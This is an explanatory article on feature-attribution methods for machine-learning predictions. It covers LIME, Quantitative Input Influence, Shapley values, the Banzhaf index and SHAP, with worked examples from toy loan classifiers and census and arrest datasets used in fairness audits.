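# Feature-attribution explanations: what the top features and their weights say about a machine-learning prediction

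## What a list of weighted features reports

A feature-attribution explanation is a short list of features and their weights for one prediction by a machine-learning model. A feature is an input variable, such as income or the presence of a word in an email. Its weight is a signed number that an explanation method has calculated for that prediction. The sign marks whether the feature counts towards the output (positive) or against it (negative). Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe feature attribution as one of the dominant interfaces between complex predictive models and their users. Much of the practice goes back to two papers from 2016. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, measured how far an output shifts when a random value replaces one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Why Should I Trust You?*,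 presented LIME, which takes its weights from a simple model fitted near the case being explained.

### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A classifier is a function that takes what someone has observed about a case, its features, and returns a guess about something unknown. A lender, for instance, might use an applicant's credit history and income to guess whether the applicant will repay. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that a classifier usually works in two steps. It first combines the features into one number, the score, and then compares the score with a threshold. Their simplest example uses the body mass index, which is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres, and flags everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. They note that this rule's accuracy is doubtful. The threshold is a separate choice from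 the score. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it forgoes by turning away a good customer has reason to raise the threshold, with the scores unchanged.

Most classifiers in use are learned from data. A developer collects training examples, which are past cases with known outcomes, and a learning algorithm searches for a scoring function that fits them. The resulting classifier can be very hard to understand. While the body mass index has two inputs and one division, a modern model may have millions of interacting variables. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) call it extremely challenging to convey the state of these variables to a layperson in a way that helps them reason about the model's behaviour. The owner may also want to keep the model secret. Wachter and colleagues list the usual reasons: trade secrets,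 the privacy of other people in the data, and the fear that applicants who understand the system will game it.

Many attribution methods avoid both obstacles because they need only black-box access, which Datta and colleagues define as complete control of the inputs and full observability of the outputs. Someone with that access can submit an altered application, note the result and repeat this thousands of times without seeing the formula. Their method also requires the dataset the system operates on. A rejected applicant normally has neither, so the list tends to come from the company that runs the model, or from an auditor or regulator to whom the company has given access. Some methods for neural networks also need access to the model's internals to calculate gradients (rates of change of the output).

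### The flu patient

The standard example of such a list is the opening figure of the LIME paper. A model predicts flu from a patient's record with five entries: sneeze, body weight, headache, no fatigue, and age. The explanation lists three of them, with sneeze and headache in green as contributing to the prediction and "no fatigue" in red as evidence against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu and decide whether to rely on the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues define "explaining a prediction" modestly, as presenting text or images that give a qualitative understanding of how the parts of a case relate to the model's output.

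Each weight in this example applies to the value that this patient has. The red entry means that the patient's lack of fatigue counts against flu, and a tired patient would get a different entry. Body weight and age are not listed, but the model may still use them, since a short list has to leave some features out. The list describes the model, whose flu score is higher because of the sneeze. The doctor needs her own medical knowledge to judge whether sneezing is good evidence of flu.

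The list is useful because its reader knows what the features mean. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis, by chance, in both the training and validation data. A model that relied on the ID number would score well on both, so the usual accuracy test would not expose the fault. A list with "patient ID" near the top would expose it to anyone who knows that an ID number has no bearing on a diagnosis.

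The features in a list may also be readable stand-ins for the inputs that the model computes with. A text classifier often works on word embeddings, which are long rows of numbers that represent words, and a weight on the 212th number in a row would mean nothing to a reader. LIME therefore assigns weights to the presence or absence of words in a text, or of patches of similar pixels in an image.

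### Global importance, counterfactuals and readable models

Such a list describes a single prediction, though people often read it as a ranking of what matters to the model in general. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses the term local interpretability for explanations of an individual prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, and global interpretability for explanations of the model's behaviour across a whole dataset. A common global measure is the permutation test, in which the analyst shuffles one column of the data, so that every patient gets some other patient's age, for example, and records how much the model's error grows. The result can differ sharply from a local list. Suppose a recent organ transplant greatly raises the risk of infection that a hospital model predicts. Few patients have had a transplant, so shuffling that column hardly changes the total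 error and the feature ranks low. For a patient who has had one, it may outweigh every other feature. The LIME team's *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, published by O'Reilly, makes the same distinction in the flu example. It says that the three symptoms may describe the model well for patients who resemble the one in the example, but probably not for all patients.

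A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, and it gives no weights. In the stock example, from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant is refused a loan on an annual income of £30,000 but would have got it on £45,000. Their general form states that certain variables had certain values and the score was *p*, and that if those variables had taken other specified values, with every other variable constant, the score would have been *p′*. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but several small changes may do, and Wachter and colleagues think it is often more helpful to offer a varied handful than only the smallest.

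A list of weighted features doesn't show what a person can do to get a different decision next time, which the field calls recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) gives the example of a fictional Alice, whose bank turns down her mortgage application. Most explanation methods would give her a reason, such as "CreditScore was too low." To act, she needs something like "Raise your income by $10,000, or get a master's degree." Alice can't work out from a large negative weight on income how much more she would need to earn, and income might have the largest weight on the list even if no income she could plausibly earn would get her over the threshold.

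Counterfactuals can also mislead, because each one describes the model's decision for only one alternative set of inputs. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, whom a bank advises to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a balance above $14,000 would serve as well as exactly $14,000, and that being two years older makes no difference. Neither assumption follows from what the bank told her. If the boundary between approval and rejection is jagged, as it can be for the tree-based models that are popular with this sort of data, both may be false even though the bank's statement is correct.

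An attribution list can also be confused with a model simple enough to read directly. The review *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* gives a linear regression with few terms and a short list of rules as typical examples of such models. A linear regression calculates its prediction directly from its coefficients. An attribution list comes from a separate procedure run afterwards on a model that nobody can read, so it can be wrong about that model. Researchers call how well an explanation matches what the model does its faithfulness. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model.

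The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for insisting on readable models in high-risk settings. The genomics review reports a reply from medicine that doctors owe their patients whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in medicine, illustrates the dilemma with a hypothetical model that uses five physiological variables and catches 75% of imminent cardiac arrests, and another that uses hundreds of variables and catches 85%. It then disputes this framing, arguing that such gaps often reflect too little effort spent on the readable model. That may well be right in many cases, but it has to be shown case by case. Readable models also have a limitation that *No silver bullet* points out, which is that an explanation read off a decision tree or a rule list can be correct but include features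 the outcome did not depend on.

### Four choices behind every list

Someone has to make four choices before the weights can be calculated: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to explain, how to summarise each feature's influence, and how many features to list. Covert and colleagues showed that 26 existing methods, including LIME, differ in the first three. They then recombined the options for those three and got more than 60 further methods, which suggests that the choices are largely independent of one another.

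A list of weighted features can explain different outputs, including the score, the yes-or-no decision and the size of the model's error. Suppose an applicant scores 0.31 where the threshold is 0.5, and a better credit history would raise the score to 0.45. Credit history then has a sizeable effect on the score but none on the decision. If the list's heading doesn't make clear which answer the weights refer to, readers can also misread the signs, because a feature that counts towards "yes" counts against "no".

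**What replaces a feature.** To find out what income contributed, a method has to compare the prediction with one made without the applicant's income. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so some methods put in zero or another neutral value, others draw incomes from a population and average the results, and a few train a new model without income as an input. These are different comparisons, and Sarpong and Commey sum up the issue with the question "Compared to what?" An income of £30,000 is high compared with no income but low compared with that of a private bank's average customer.

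Features often act together, so the effect of changing one depends on the value of another. Attribution methods handle these joint effects differently. Some change one feature at a time and leave the joint effect out. Others fit a simple additive formula, and the fit determines how the joint effect is divided among the features. A third approach adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction when it is added. That average is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory.

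**How many features to show.** Ribeiro and colleagues note that when hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly to a prediction, nobody can be expected to understand it, even if they can see every weight. LIME's user therefore sets a limit, *K*, on the number of features. The method selects *K* features and then fits weights to those alone, so a list of five is not simply the top half of a list of ten.

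None of the four choices has a neutral setting. Sarpong and Commey divide them slightly differently, into five, and conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method."

### A young applicant with a low income

A very small classifier is enough to make these choices visible. Datta and colleagues use one with two features, age and income, each of which takes two values. It returns yes if the person is old and has a high income, and no in every other case:

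*c*(age, income) = 1 if age = old and income = high; otherwise 0.

The example doesn't specify a population, and several methods need one to draw replacement values from. Suppose half of all people are old, and 40% of both the old and the young have a high income, so age and income are independent. Multiplying the shares gives the sizes of the four groups.

| | Low income | High income |
|---|---|---|
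| **Young** | 30% of people: no | 20% of people: no |
| **Old** | 30% of people: no | 20% of people: yes |

The model approves one applicant in five. Some of the refusals are easy to explain. An old applicant with a low income would have been approved with a high one, so income explains the refusal. Age explains the refusal of a young applicant with a high income in the same way.

The hard case is the applicant who is young and has a low income. If only the income changes to high, or only the age changes to old, the prediction is still no. Changing both produces a yes, and this is also the counterfactual explanation. The whole model fits on one line, but weights for age and income can't simply be read off it. Datta and colleagues consider it misleading to say that neither feature had any influence. If both had some, a method's designers still have to decide how much to assign to each, and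 whether it should matter that old age is more common in this population than a high income.

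## Influence measured by replacing an input's value

Quantitative Input Influence (QII) handles a missing input by substituting another person's value. To find out how much an applicant's income mattered, an analyst replaces it with the income of a random member of the population, leaves every other entry unchanged and runs the model again. Because the substituted income may be close to the applicant's own, the analyst repeats this with many people and averages the results. The influence of income is the original result minus that average.

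Datta and colleagues write this as

influence of *i* = *Q*(*X*) − *Q*(*X*₋ᵢ*U*ᵢ).

Here *Q* is the quantity of interest, the number about the model's behaviour that the analyst wants to explain. *X* stands for the real inputs, *U*ᵢ for a random value of input *i*, and *X*₋ᵢ*U*ᵢ for the real inputs with that value in place of the original. This version is called unary QII because it replaces one input at a time. The analyst draws the random value from input *i*'s distribution in the population, independently of the rest of the record. In real data, a high income tends to go with a certain age and education. A randomly drawn income has no such connection to the rest of the applicant's record, so any change in the output must come from the income entry itself.

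### One person, a group, or the gap between groups

For one person, *Q* is the probability that the model returns a yes. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same inputs, *Q* is either 1 or 0. The age-and-income classifier introduced above approves only people who are old and have a high income, so *Q* starts at 1 for an old applicant with a high income. Replacing the applicant's age with a random one, which is "old" half the time, lowers *Q* to 0.5, so age has an influence of 0.5. A random income is high 40% of the time, so replacing income lowers *Q* to 0.4 and income has an influence of 0.6. The other rows are calculated the same way.

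| Applicant | Decision | Influence of age | Influence of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | yes | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Old, low income | no | 0 | −0.4 |
| Young, high income | no | −0.5 | 0 |
| Young, low income | no | 0 | 0 |

A negative number means the applicant's own value makes a yes less likely than a random value would. The classifier's formula treats age and income identically. Income gets the larger weight in the first row only because high incomes are rarer than old age in this population.

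Positive and negative influences can cancel when averaged. Age has an influence of 0.5 for one fifth of the population and −0.5 for another fifth, so its average is zero even though the classifier uses it. For population averages, Datta and colleagues therefore define *Q* as the probability that a person gets the decision they actually got. The influence of an input is then the probability that replacing it changes the decision, in either direction. Averaged over everyone, this influence is 0.20 for age and 0.24 for income.

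For a group, *Q* is the share of its members whom the classifier approves. The classifier approves 40% of old people. If their ages were replaced with random ones, it would approve 20%, so age has an influence of 0.2 on the group's approval rate. Old people's incomes are distributed like everyone else's, so replacing them with random ones would leave the rate at 40%, and income has no influence on it.

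For a disparity, *Q* is the absolute difference between a group's approval rate and that of everyone else. The gap between old and young applicants is 0.4. Replacing ages with random values closes it completely, while doing the same to incomes leaves it unchanged. So income is the most influential input for the one applicant who succeeds but has no influence on this gap. US employment practice usually compares groups by a ratio, with a rule of thumb that a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for others. Datta and colleagues use the difference because the ratio becomes unstable when the model approves few people.

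The output can also be a number. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017) applies the one-person formula to the rating a recommendation system predicts for a particular user and film. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues point out in *Supervising Feature Influence* (2018) that the permutation test for global importance follows the same pattern. Unlike that test, QII can be computed without knowing the correct outputs, because it measures the change in the output rather than the increase in error.

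### Gender and lifting ability

The main example in the QII paper is a hiring system for a moving company. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Male applicants can lift more on average, and the system hires more of them. Nobody can tell from those facts alone whether the system selects for strength or for gender. The difference matters legally because the company may be able to defend a strength requirement as a business necessity.

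In the example, the system approves 20% of women. When the analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random one, the number of approvals stays the same. When she does the same with lifting ability, the hiring of women rises by 20%. She concludes that lifting ability influences women's chances more than gender does. Shayak Sen, who co-wrote the paper, described the individual version of this test in *Transparency reports make AI decision-making accountable* (2016), a Carnegie Mellon University press release. That version holds lifting ability fixed, varies gender, and checks whether the decision changes.

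For example, suppose half the applicants are women, 20% of the women and 60% of the men can lift the weights, and the system hires exactly the people who can. Gender has a correlation of about 0.41 with the decision, but its influence on the women's hiring rate is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0 because the system doesn't use it. Replacing each woman's lifting ability with a random draw from the whole pool would raise the women's hiring rate to 40%, so the influence of lifting ability is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20.

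Suppose a second company's system hires every man and no woman from the same pool. Lifting ability has the same correlation of 0.41 with these decisions but no influence on them, while gender has an influence of 0 − 0.50 = −0.50 on the women's hiring rate. The unused input therefore has the same correlation with the decisions in both companies, even though its QII is zero in each.

### An earlier measure that needed near-identical records

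QII grew out of a measure that needed no access to the model, only a set of records and the outcomes that an unknown classifier had given them. Datta, Datta and colleagues described it in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015). To score a feature, they counted how often records that differed only in that feature also had different outcomes. They proved that, apart from a constant factor, this count is the only measure that meets three conditions: renaming features or their values does not change the scores, a feature that never affects the outcome scores zero, and evidence from separate batches of records with the same outcome adds up.

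They tested the measure on Google's advertising, using 1,200 simulated browsers to collect 32,451 ads. The browsers had twelve user profiles, which combined two genders, three age bands and two languages. Language had the most influence on the ads overall, at 0.141, compared with 0.124 for gender and 0.120 for age. The highest influence on any single ad was 0.167, for language on a Spanish-language ad shown only to browsers set to Spanish. That result is reassuring but hardly surprising, and the paper describes its experiments as illustrative.

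The count worked there because the experimenters had built the profiles themselves, and every profile had neighbours that differed from it in only one feature. Ordinary datasets contain few such pairs. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) considers the same count for 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, with each pixel as a feature. Every pixel had an influence of zero, because no two photographs differed in only one pixel. QII avoids this problem by constructing the missing neighbour and running the model on it, but the constructed neighbour sometimes describes a person who could not exist.

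### Tests on income and arrest records

Datta and colleagues tried QII on classifiers trained on two public datasets. The first, "adult", is a sample of US census records, and the classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second comes from a survey that followed young Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the classifiers used age, gender, race, region, smoking and drug use to predict whether someone had a history of arrest. The models were demonstrations that no lender or police force used.

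In the first experiment, they trained each type of classifier twice, once with gender as an input and once without. They then measured how strongly gender was associated with the outputs and how much it influenced them on average across people.

| Data and model | Correlation, gender included | Correlation, gender left out | QII, gender included | QII, gender left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
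| Income, kernel SVM | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Income, decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Income, random forest | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, kernel SVM | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Arrests, random forest | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0 |

Removing gender from the inputs barely changes the correlation, and in two of the eight cases it raises it. Two other measures of association, mutual information and the Jaccard index, change about as little. The disparate impact ratio changes more, but not in a consistent direction. For decision trees, it rises from 0.302 to 0.377 on the income data and falls from 0.335 to 0.228 on the arrests data. An auditor could not tell from any of these figures which of the two classifiers had access to gender.

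The zeros in the last column are guaranteed, because those models don't receive gender as an input. The column with gender included is more informative. The two random forests have fairly similar correlations with gender, 0.218 and 0.262, but replacing gender with a random value changes the income prediction 1.2% of the time and the arrest prediction 10.9% of the time.

Across all inputs, marital status had the largest average influence on a decision forest's income predictions, followed by occupation. Race and gender had less influence. For arrest predictions, drug history had the most influence, followed by gender.

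Datta and colleagues next planted discrimination in the income data to test whether QII would detect it. They gave everyone a random ZIP code and designated a fraction of the codes as discriminatory. Any member of the protected group with one of those codes automatically got a negative outcome. As the fraction rose, the influence of gender rose almost linearly, while the influence of marital status fell because fewer people's outcomes still depended on it. The nearly linear rise makes sense because the codes were random, so each additional discriminatory code added roughly the same number of people whose outcome depended on gender.

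This form of discrimination was easy to detect because the planted rule used group membership directly. Historical redlining instead worked through neighbourhoods whose residents were mostly of one race. If a model used only the ZIP code, race would have a measured influence of exactly zero on its decisions, however unequal they were.

The disparity version of QII is meant for such proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. On the income data, random values for marital status narrowed the gap between men's and women's rates of predicted high income by 0.09. Random values for sex itself narrowed it by only 0.07. Datta and colleagues conclude that marital status, and not sex, has the highest influence on the gap. Another input had an effect of the same size in the opposite direction: random values for "relationship", which records a person's place in the household,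 widened the gap by 0.09. (Their chart gives the change after replacement, which reverses the sign in their definition, so reductions appear there as negative numbers.)

In the arrests data, replacing drug history with random values widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, while replacing race with random values narrowed it by 0.01. For an auditor who wanted to bring the groups' rates closer together, it would have been a mistake to remove drug history from this model as a proxy for race, even though the two are correlated.

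Datta and colleagues also say that a classifier would be fairer if it did not use the inputs that widen the gap. I would read "did not use" narrowly.

The figures come from feeding random values to a trained model. A developer who deletes the marital status column and trains again gets a different model, which can recover much of the same information from the remaining columns, as the classifiers without gender did. In this passage, "fairer" means only "closer to equal rates". Datta and colleagues stress elsewhere that QII does not define fairness, and that people must judge whether a proxy, such as a standardised test score in university admissions, is acceptable.

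### What the analyst needs

Researchers who study online services from outside usually lack the black-box access that QII requires, because they control only some of the inputs.

The analyst draws replacement values from the dataset that the system operates on and doesn't have to try them all. A sample of log(2/δ)/2ε² draws is enough to estimate the influence to within ε with probability 1 − δ, whatever the size of the dataset. With 37,000 samples, computing average QII took about a second on an ordinary computer for three of the four model types. The kernel SVM, which is slow to run even once, took 323 seconds.

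Publishing the results could reveal something about the people whose records are in the dataset. Datta and colleagues add a little random noise to prevent this. The noise is negligible for most measures, but it affects disparity figures more when a group is small. For the 271 people in the racial category "other", the noise had a 13% chance of exceeding 0.005, the level at which the researchers considered a figure no longer useful.

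Finally, the inputs have to mean something to the reader, which is why Datta and colleagues leave out image and speech recognition.

### A causal claim about the model

The change in the model's output after a replacement is a causal effect of the input on the model. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) makes this precise by separating a person's true features from the inputs the algorithm receives, which are normally the same. In a QII test, the analyst changes the input while the person stays the same, so the test needs no assumptions about how age, marriage and income affect one another in the real world.

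Measuring influence by replacing an input's value can't settle questions about the people being classified, because it only tests the classifier. Marital status had the most influence on the income classifier's predictions, but this doesn't show that marrying raises anyone's pay. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature causally null if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged. To find out whether marital status is causally null for pay, an analyst would have to know what people would earn if they married or divorced, and querying the classifier can't supply that.

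Even a very accurate model may rely on inputs that have little to do with the real causes of the outcome. Sen and colleagues give an example in which young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. One model uses only income, another uses only age, and a third combines both. All three make nearly the same predictions for real applicants, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. Varying income while holding age fixed distinguishes them.

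Sen and colleagues also prove a result about features whose replacement often produces records of a kind that almost never occurs in the real data. Let γ be the probability of producing such a record. For any model, however little influence the feature has in it, there is another model that agrees with it on nearly all real cases but in which the feature has an influence of at least γ/2. Training for accuracy alone therefore does not determine the influences, and another training run might produce quite different ones. Sen and colleagues propose having an expert label some of the artificial records and training the model on those as well.

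Unary QII on decisions also captures only the direct use of an input. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* states that the method is meant to measure explicit use and leave out use through correlated features. A presentation by Friedler (2023) describes a separate audit for indirect influence, in which the auditor removes a feature along with any information about it in the other features, then tests how much worse the model performs. If gender has zero influence by the direct measure, the model does not use the gender entry itself, but its decisions may still be much worse for women.

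### People for whom every input scores zero

The more serious difficulty is that every input can have an influence of zero, even when the question is only about direct use. Datta and colleagues calculated the influence of each input of an income classifier for 19,537 individuals. For more than half of them, all thirteen inputs had an influence of zero, so a personal report for any of these people would list only zeros.

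A likely reason is that the classifier outputs a yes or a no. Someone whose score is far below the threshold stays below it no matter which single entry the analyst replaces. Explaining the score instead of the decision would give many of these people nonzero weights, but this would not always work, because some models respond only when several inputs change together.

For the young applicant with a low income, age and income both score zero, yet if the analyst replaces both entries at once, the applicant gets a yes one time in five.

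## Dividing influence among features that act together

To give this applicant's age and income any weight, an analyst has to measure what the two do together. Datta and colleagues define the influence of a set of inputs in the same way as the influence of one, except that the analyst replaces every input in the set at once:

influence of *S* = *Q*(*X*) − *Q*(*X*₋ₛ*U*ₛ).

The replacement values all come from one randomly chosen person, so age and income still go together as they do in the population. The young applicant with a low income gets a yes one time in five after both replacements, so the set {age, income} has an influence of 0 − 0.20 = −0.20 for this applicant.

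The marginal influence of adding an input to a set is the influence of the set with the input minus the influence of the set without it. Replacing income alone adds nothing, but replacing it after age has been replaced adds −0.20. A single weight for income has to combine these two figures.

### Averaging over every order

Datta, Sen and Zick combine the influences of sets of features using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide jointly earned money. Players enter a room one at a time in random order, and each is paid the amount their arrival adds to what the people in the room can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average of these payments over all possible orders. Here the features are the players, and a set's influence replaces its earnings. Game theorists call the function *v* that gives an amount for every set a "game".

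Two features can come in two orders. For the young applicant with a low income, they work out as follows.

- Age first: age adds 0, then income adds −0.20 − 0 = −0.20.
- Income first: income adds 0, then age adds −0.20 − 0 = −0.20.

Each feature's average is (0 − 0.20) / 2 = −0.10. The shares are equal even though high incomes are rarer than old age in this population, because neither replacement has any effect without the other.

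For an old applicant with a low income, the roles of age and income are less symmetrical. Age alone has an influence of 0 and income alone has an influence of −0.40, as before. Replacing both gives a yes 20% of the time, so their combined influence is −0.20.

- Age first: age adds 0, then income adds −0.20 − 0 = −0.20.
- Income first: income adds −0.40, then age adds −0.20 − (−0.40) = +0.20.

Income averages (−0.20 − 0.40) / 2 = −0.30 and age averages (0 + 0.20) / 2 = +0.10. The positive weight for age comes entirely from the second order. When income is random, an old person gets a yes 40% of the time and a person of random age gets one only 20% of the time, so being old helps. The same steps give the other two rows.

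| Applicant | Decision | Influence of both together | Weight of age | Weight of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, high income | yes | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Old, low income | no | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Young, high income | no | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| Young, low income | no | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

With more features, many orders put the same set in front of a given feature, and the usual formula groups them:

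φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *n* is the total number of features. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three features, that share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set containing one of the other two, and 1/3 for the set containing both. The second bracket is the marginal influence.

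### The conditions that single out the Shapley value

An analyst could average marginal influences in other ways. The usual defence of the Shapley value is a proof that it is the only division that meets a short list of conditions, called axioms.

Symmetry requires equal weights for two features that add the same amount to every set containing neither of them. Age and income do this for the young applicant with a low income, which is why their weights are equal. The dummy axiom gives a weight of zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Efficiency, also known as completeness, requires the weights to sum to the influence of all the features together, which is the person's own result minus the population average. This is 0 − 0.20 for each refused applicant in the table and 1 − 0.20 for the approved one.

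Additivity requires that if an analyst adds together two games with the same players, set by set, each feature's weight in the combined game equals the sum of its weights in the original two.

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies all four axioms. Sarpong and Commey sketch why, starting with simple games in which one particular group earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives outsiders nothing, while symmetry and efficiency divide the 1 equally within the group. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so additivity determines the features' shares in it too. For instance, the game for the old applicant with a low income is −0.40 times the game for income alone plus 0.20 times the game for the pair. Income gets −0.40 + 0.10 = −0.30 and age gets 0.10, as before.

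Datta and colleagues accept the first three axioms but think additivity makes little intuitive sense when the game measures influence. For example, multiplying *Q* by a constant would have to multiply every feature's influence by the same constant, which they find hard to justify. This isn't the best example, because efficiency already forces the total to grow with *Q*, and most people would expect every weight to become 100 times larger when a lender reports its scores in percentage points instead of fractions. The objection is more convincing for two unrelated quantities, such as one person's chance of approval and the gap between two groups, because there is no obvious reason to add those quantities, let alone to require that their weights add up.

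They therefore rely on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young published in 1985, which replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that if a feature adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, its weight in the first game must be at least as large, and strictly larger if it adds strictly more to some set. Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of someone who receives reports on two loan applications. If gender had a consistently higher effect in one application, the report on that application should show a larger weight for gender. Young proved that the Shapley value is the only measure that satisfies symmetry, efficiency and monotonicity.

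Both theorems lead to the same formula, so changing the axioms doesn't change any of the weights. The formula is additive whether or not additivity is an appealing assumption, but the new axioms give a better reason for using the formula.

### Choices that the theorems do not make

Both theorems apply to a game that someone has already chosen, and that choice can change the weights even when the classifier and the axioms stay the same. For an old applicant with a low income, the weight of income is −0.30 when *Q* is that person's chance of approval. If *Q* is instead the gap between the approval rates of old and young people, the weight of income is zero and age gets the full 0.40. The analyst also has to choose which values to draw as replacements, and Sarpong and Commey stress that the axioms don't settle this choice either.

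Someone who has chosen a game can still reject the axioms. The best-known alternative to the Shapley value is the Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power. It averages a feature's contribution equally over every set of the other features, while the Shapley value averages it over every order. The results are identical when there are two features. Suppose that replacing three features together has an influence of −0.24 on an applicant's result, and replacing any one or two of them has none. The Shapley value gives each feature −0.08. For the Banzhaf index, the other two features can form four sets (neither, either one, or both), and a feature contributes only when both others have been replaced, so its index is −0.24 / 4 = −0.06. The three indices sum to −0.18 instead of −0.24, which violates the efficiency axiom.

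In exchange, the Banzhaf index preserves two features' combined value when an analyst merges them into one, and the Shapley value does not always do this. Merging two of the three features leaves their combined Banzhaf value at −0.12 but changes their combined Shapley value from −0.16 to −0.12. A feature's Shapley value can therefore depend on how many columns the developer used to store the other information.

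Datta and colleagues suggest the Banzhaf index where only large sets of features are likely to matter, because most sets of the other features contain about half of them. The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, which suits cases where small sets may also matter. They add that neither measure accounts for which interventions are possible or desirable. If only a few inputs can change at once, they think it reasonable to average over only small sets. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, go further and see no strong justification for averaging over all subsets.

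### Mr. X, Mr. Y and Mr. Z

For many people, every input has zero influence when measured alone, but some inputs have nonzero Shapley values. Datta, Sen and Zick illustrate reports based on Shapley values with three individuals, each classified by a decision forest, which combines many decision trees.

Mr. X is 23, was born in Vietnam, has never married, left school in the 11th grade and works in craft and repair. He also has capital gains of $14,344. The income classifier puts him in the low-income group, although only 2.1% of people with capital gains above $10,000 are recorded as having low incomes. Datta and colleagues imagine he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin led to the result. In the report explaining his classification, marital status, relationship and education have the most influence on the negative result. Capital gain is at the opposite end of the chart,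 presumably because it counted most in his favour.

Race and country rank well below those three, which addresses his suspicion about their direct use. The ranking doesn't show whether a man's marital status is a good reason to doubt his income, or whether marital status is a proxy for something else.

Mr. Y is 27, works in fishing, has only a preschool education and reports capital gains of $41,310. He is classified as having a low income, and his occupation has the most influence on that classification. The census data include his schooling twice, as a level and as a number. On his chart, the number comes second, after occupation, while the level is near the other end. Datta, Sen and Zick comment that his low level of education was not very important to the classifier, but a reader would have to consider both columns together to know how much his schooling mattered. Merging the columns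 before calculating their influence could give a different total from adding their weights afterwards.

Mr. Z, from the arrests data, is a Black man born in 1984 who lives in the western United States and has no history of drug use or smoking, yet the classifier predicts that he has a history of arrest. Race, birth year and gender have the most influence on that prediction. Drug use and smoking, which would normally suggest an arrest, are at the other end of his chart. Datta and colleagues conclude that the model is actively using race.

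That conclusion is sound, because the weights come from replacing the race entry and running the model again. It would have been easy to miss in a global ranking, where race came only fourth of the classifier's six inputs when averaged over everyone. The developers could have known that the model might use race, since race was an input, but they needed a test of this kind to learn that it would come first for a man with a clean record.

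### From QII to SHAP

The Shapley value reached most of its present users through another method. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They observed that six existing methods, including LIME and QII, all explain a prediction with a formula of the same form:

*g*(*z*) = φ₀ + φ₁*z*₁ + … + φₙ*z*ₙ.

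Each *z* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is missing, φ₀ is the starting value, and the other φs are the weights. They then looked for weights that meet three conditions. Local accuracy requires φ₀ and the weights to sum to the model's output, and missingness requires a missing feature to have zero weight. The third condition, consistency, is close to Young's monotonicity. They adapted Young's proof to show that only the Shapley values meet all three conditions. Any method of this form that produces other weights must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

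QII starts with the applicant's own record and replaces features, while SHAP starts with the average prediction and adds the applicant's features one at a time. For the young applicant with a low income, the average is 0.20. Adding "young" lowers the expected output to 0, and then adding "low income" changes nothing. These are the steps of the income-first calculation above, in reverse. Since the Shapley value averages over all orders, both directions give each feature a weight of −0.10. Lundberg and Lee say their estimate is equivalent to QII's if the features are independent. When features are related, their definition uses the average output among people who share the known values, which defines a different game.

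Others had applied the Shapley value to predictions before either paper. Sarpong and Commey credit Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko with using it, before SHAP existed, to divide the difference between a prediction and its expected value among the features, and with estimating the result by sampling. SHAP added a link to methods that were not based on game theory, a faster way to calculate the weights, and published code.

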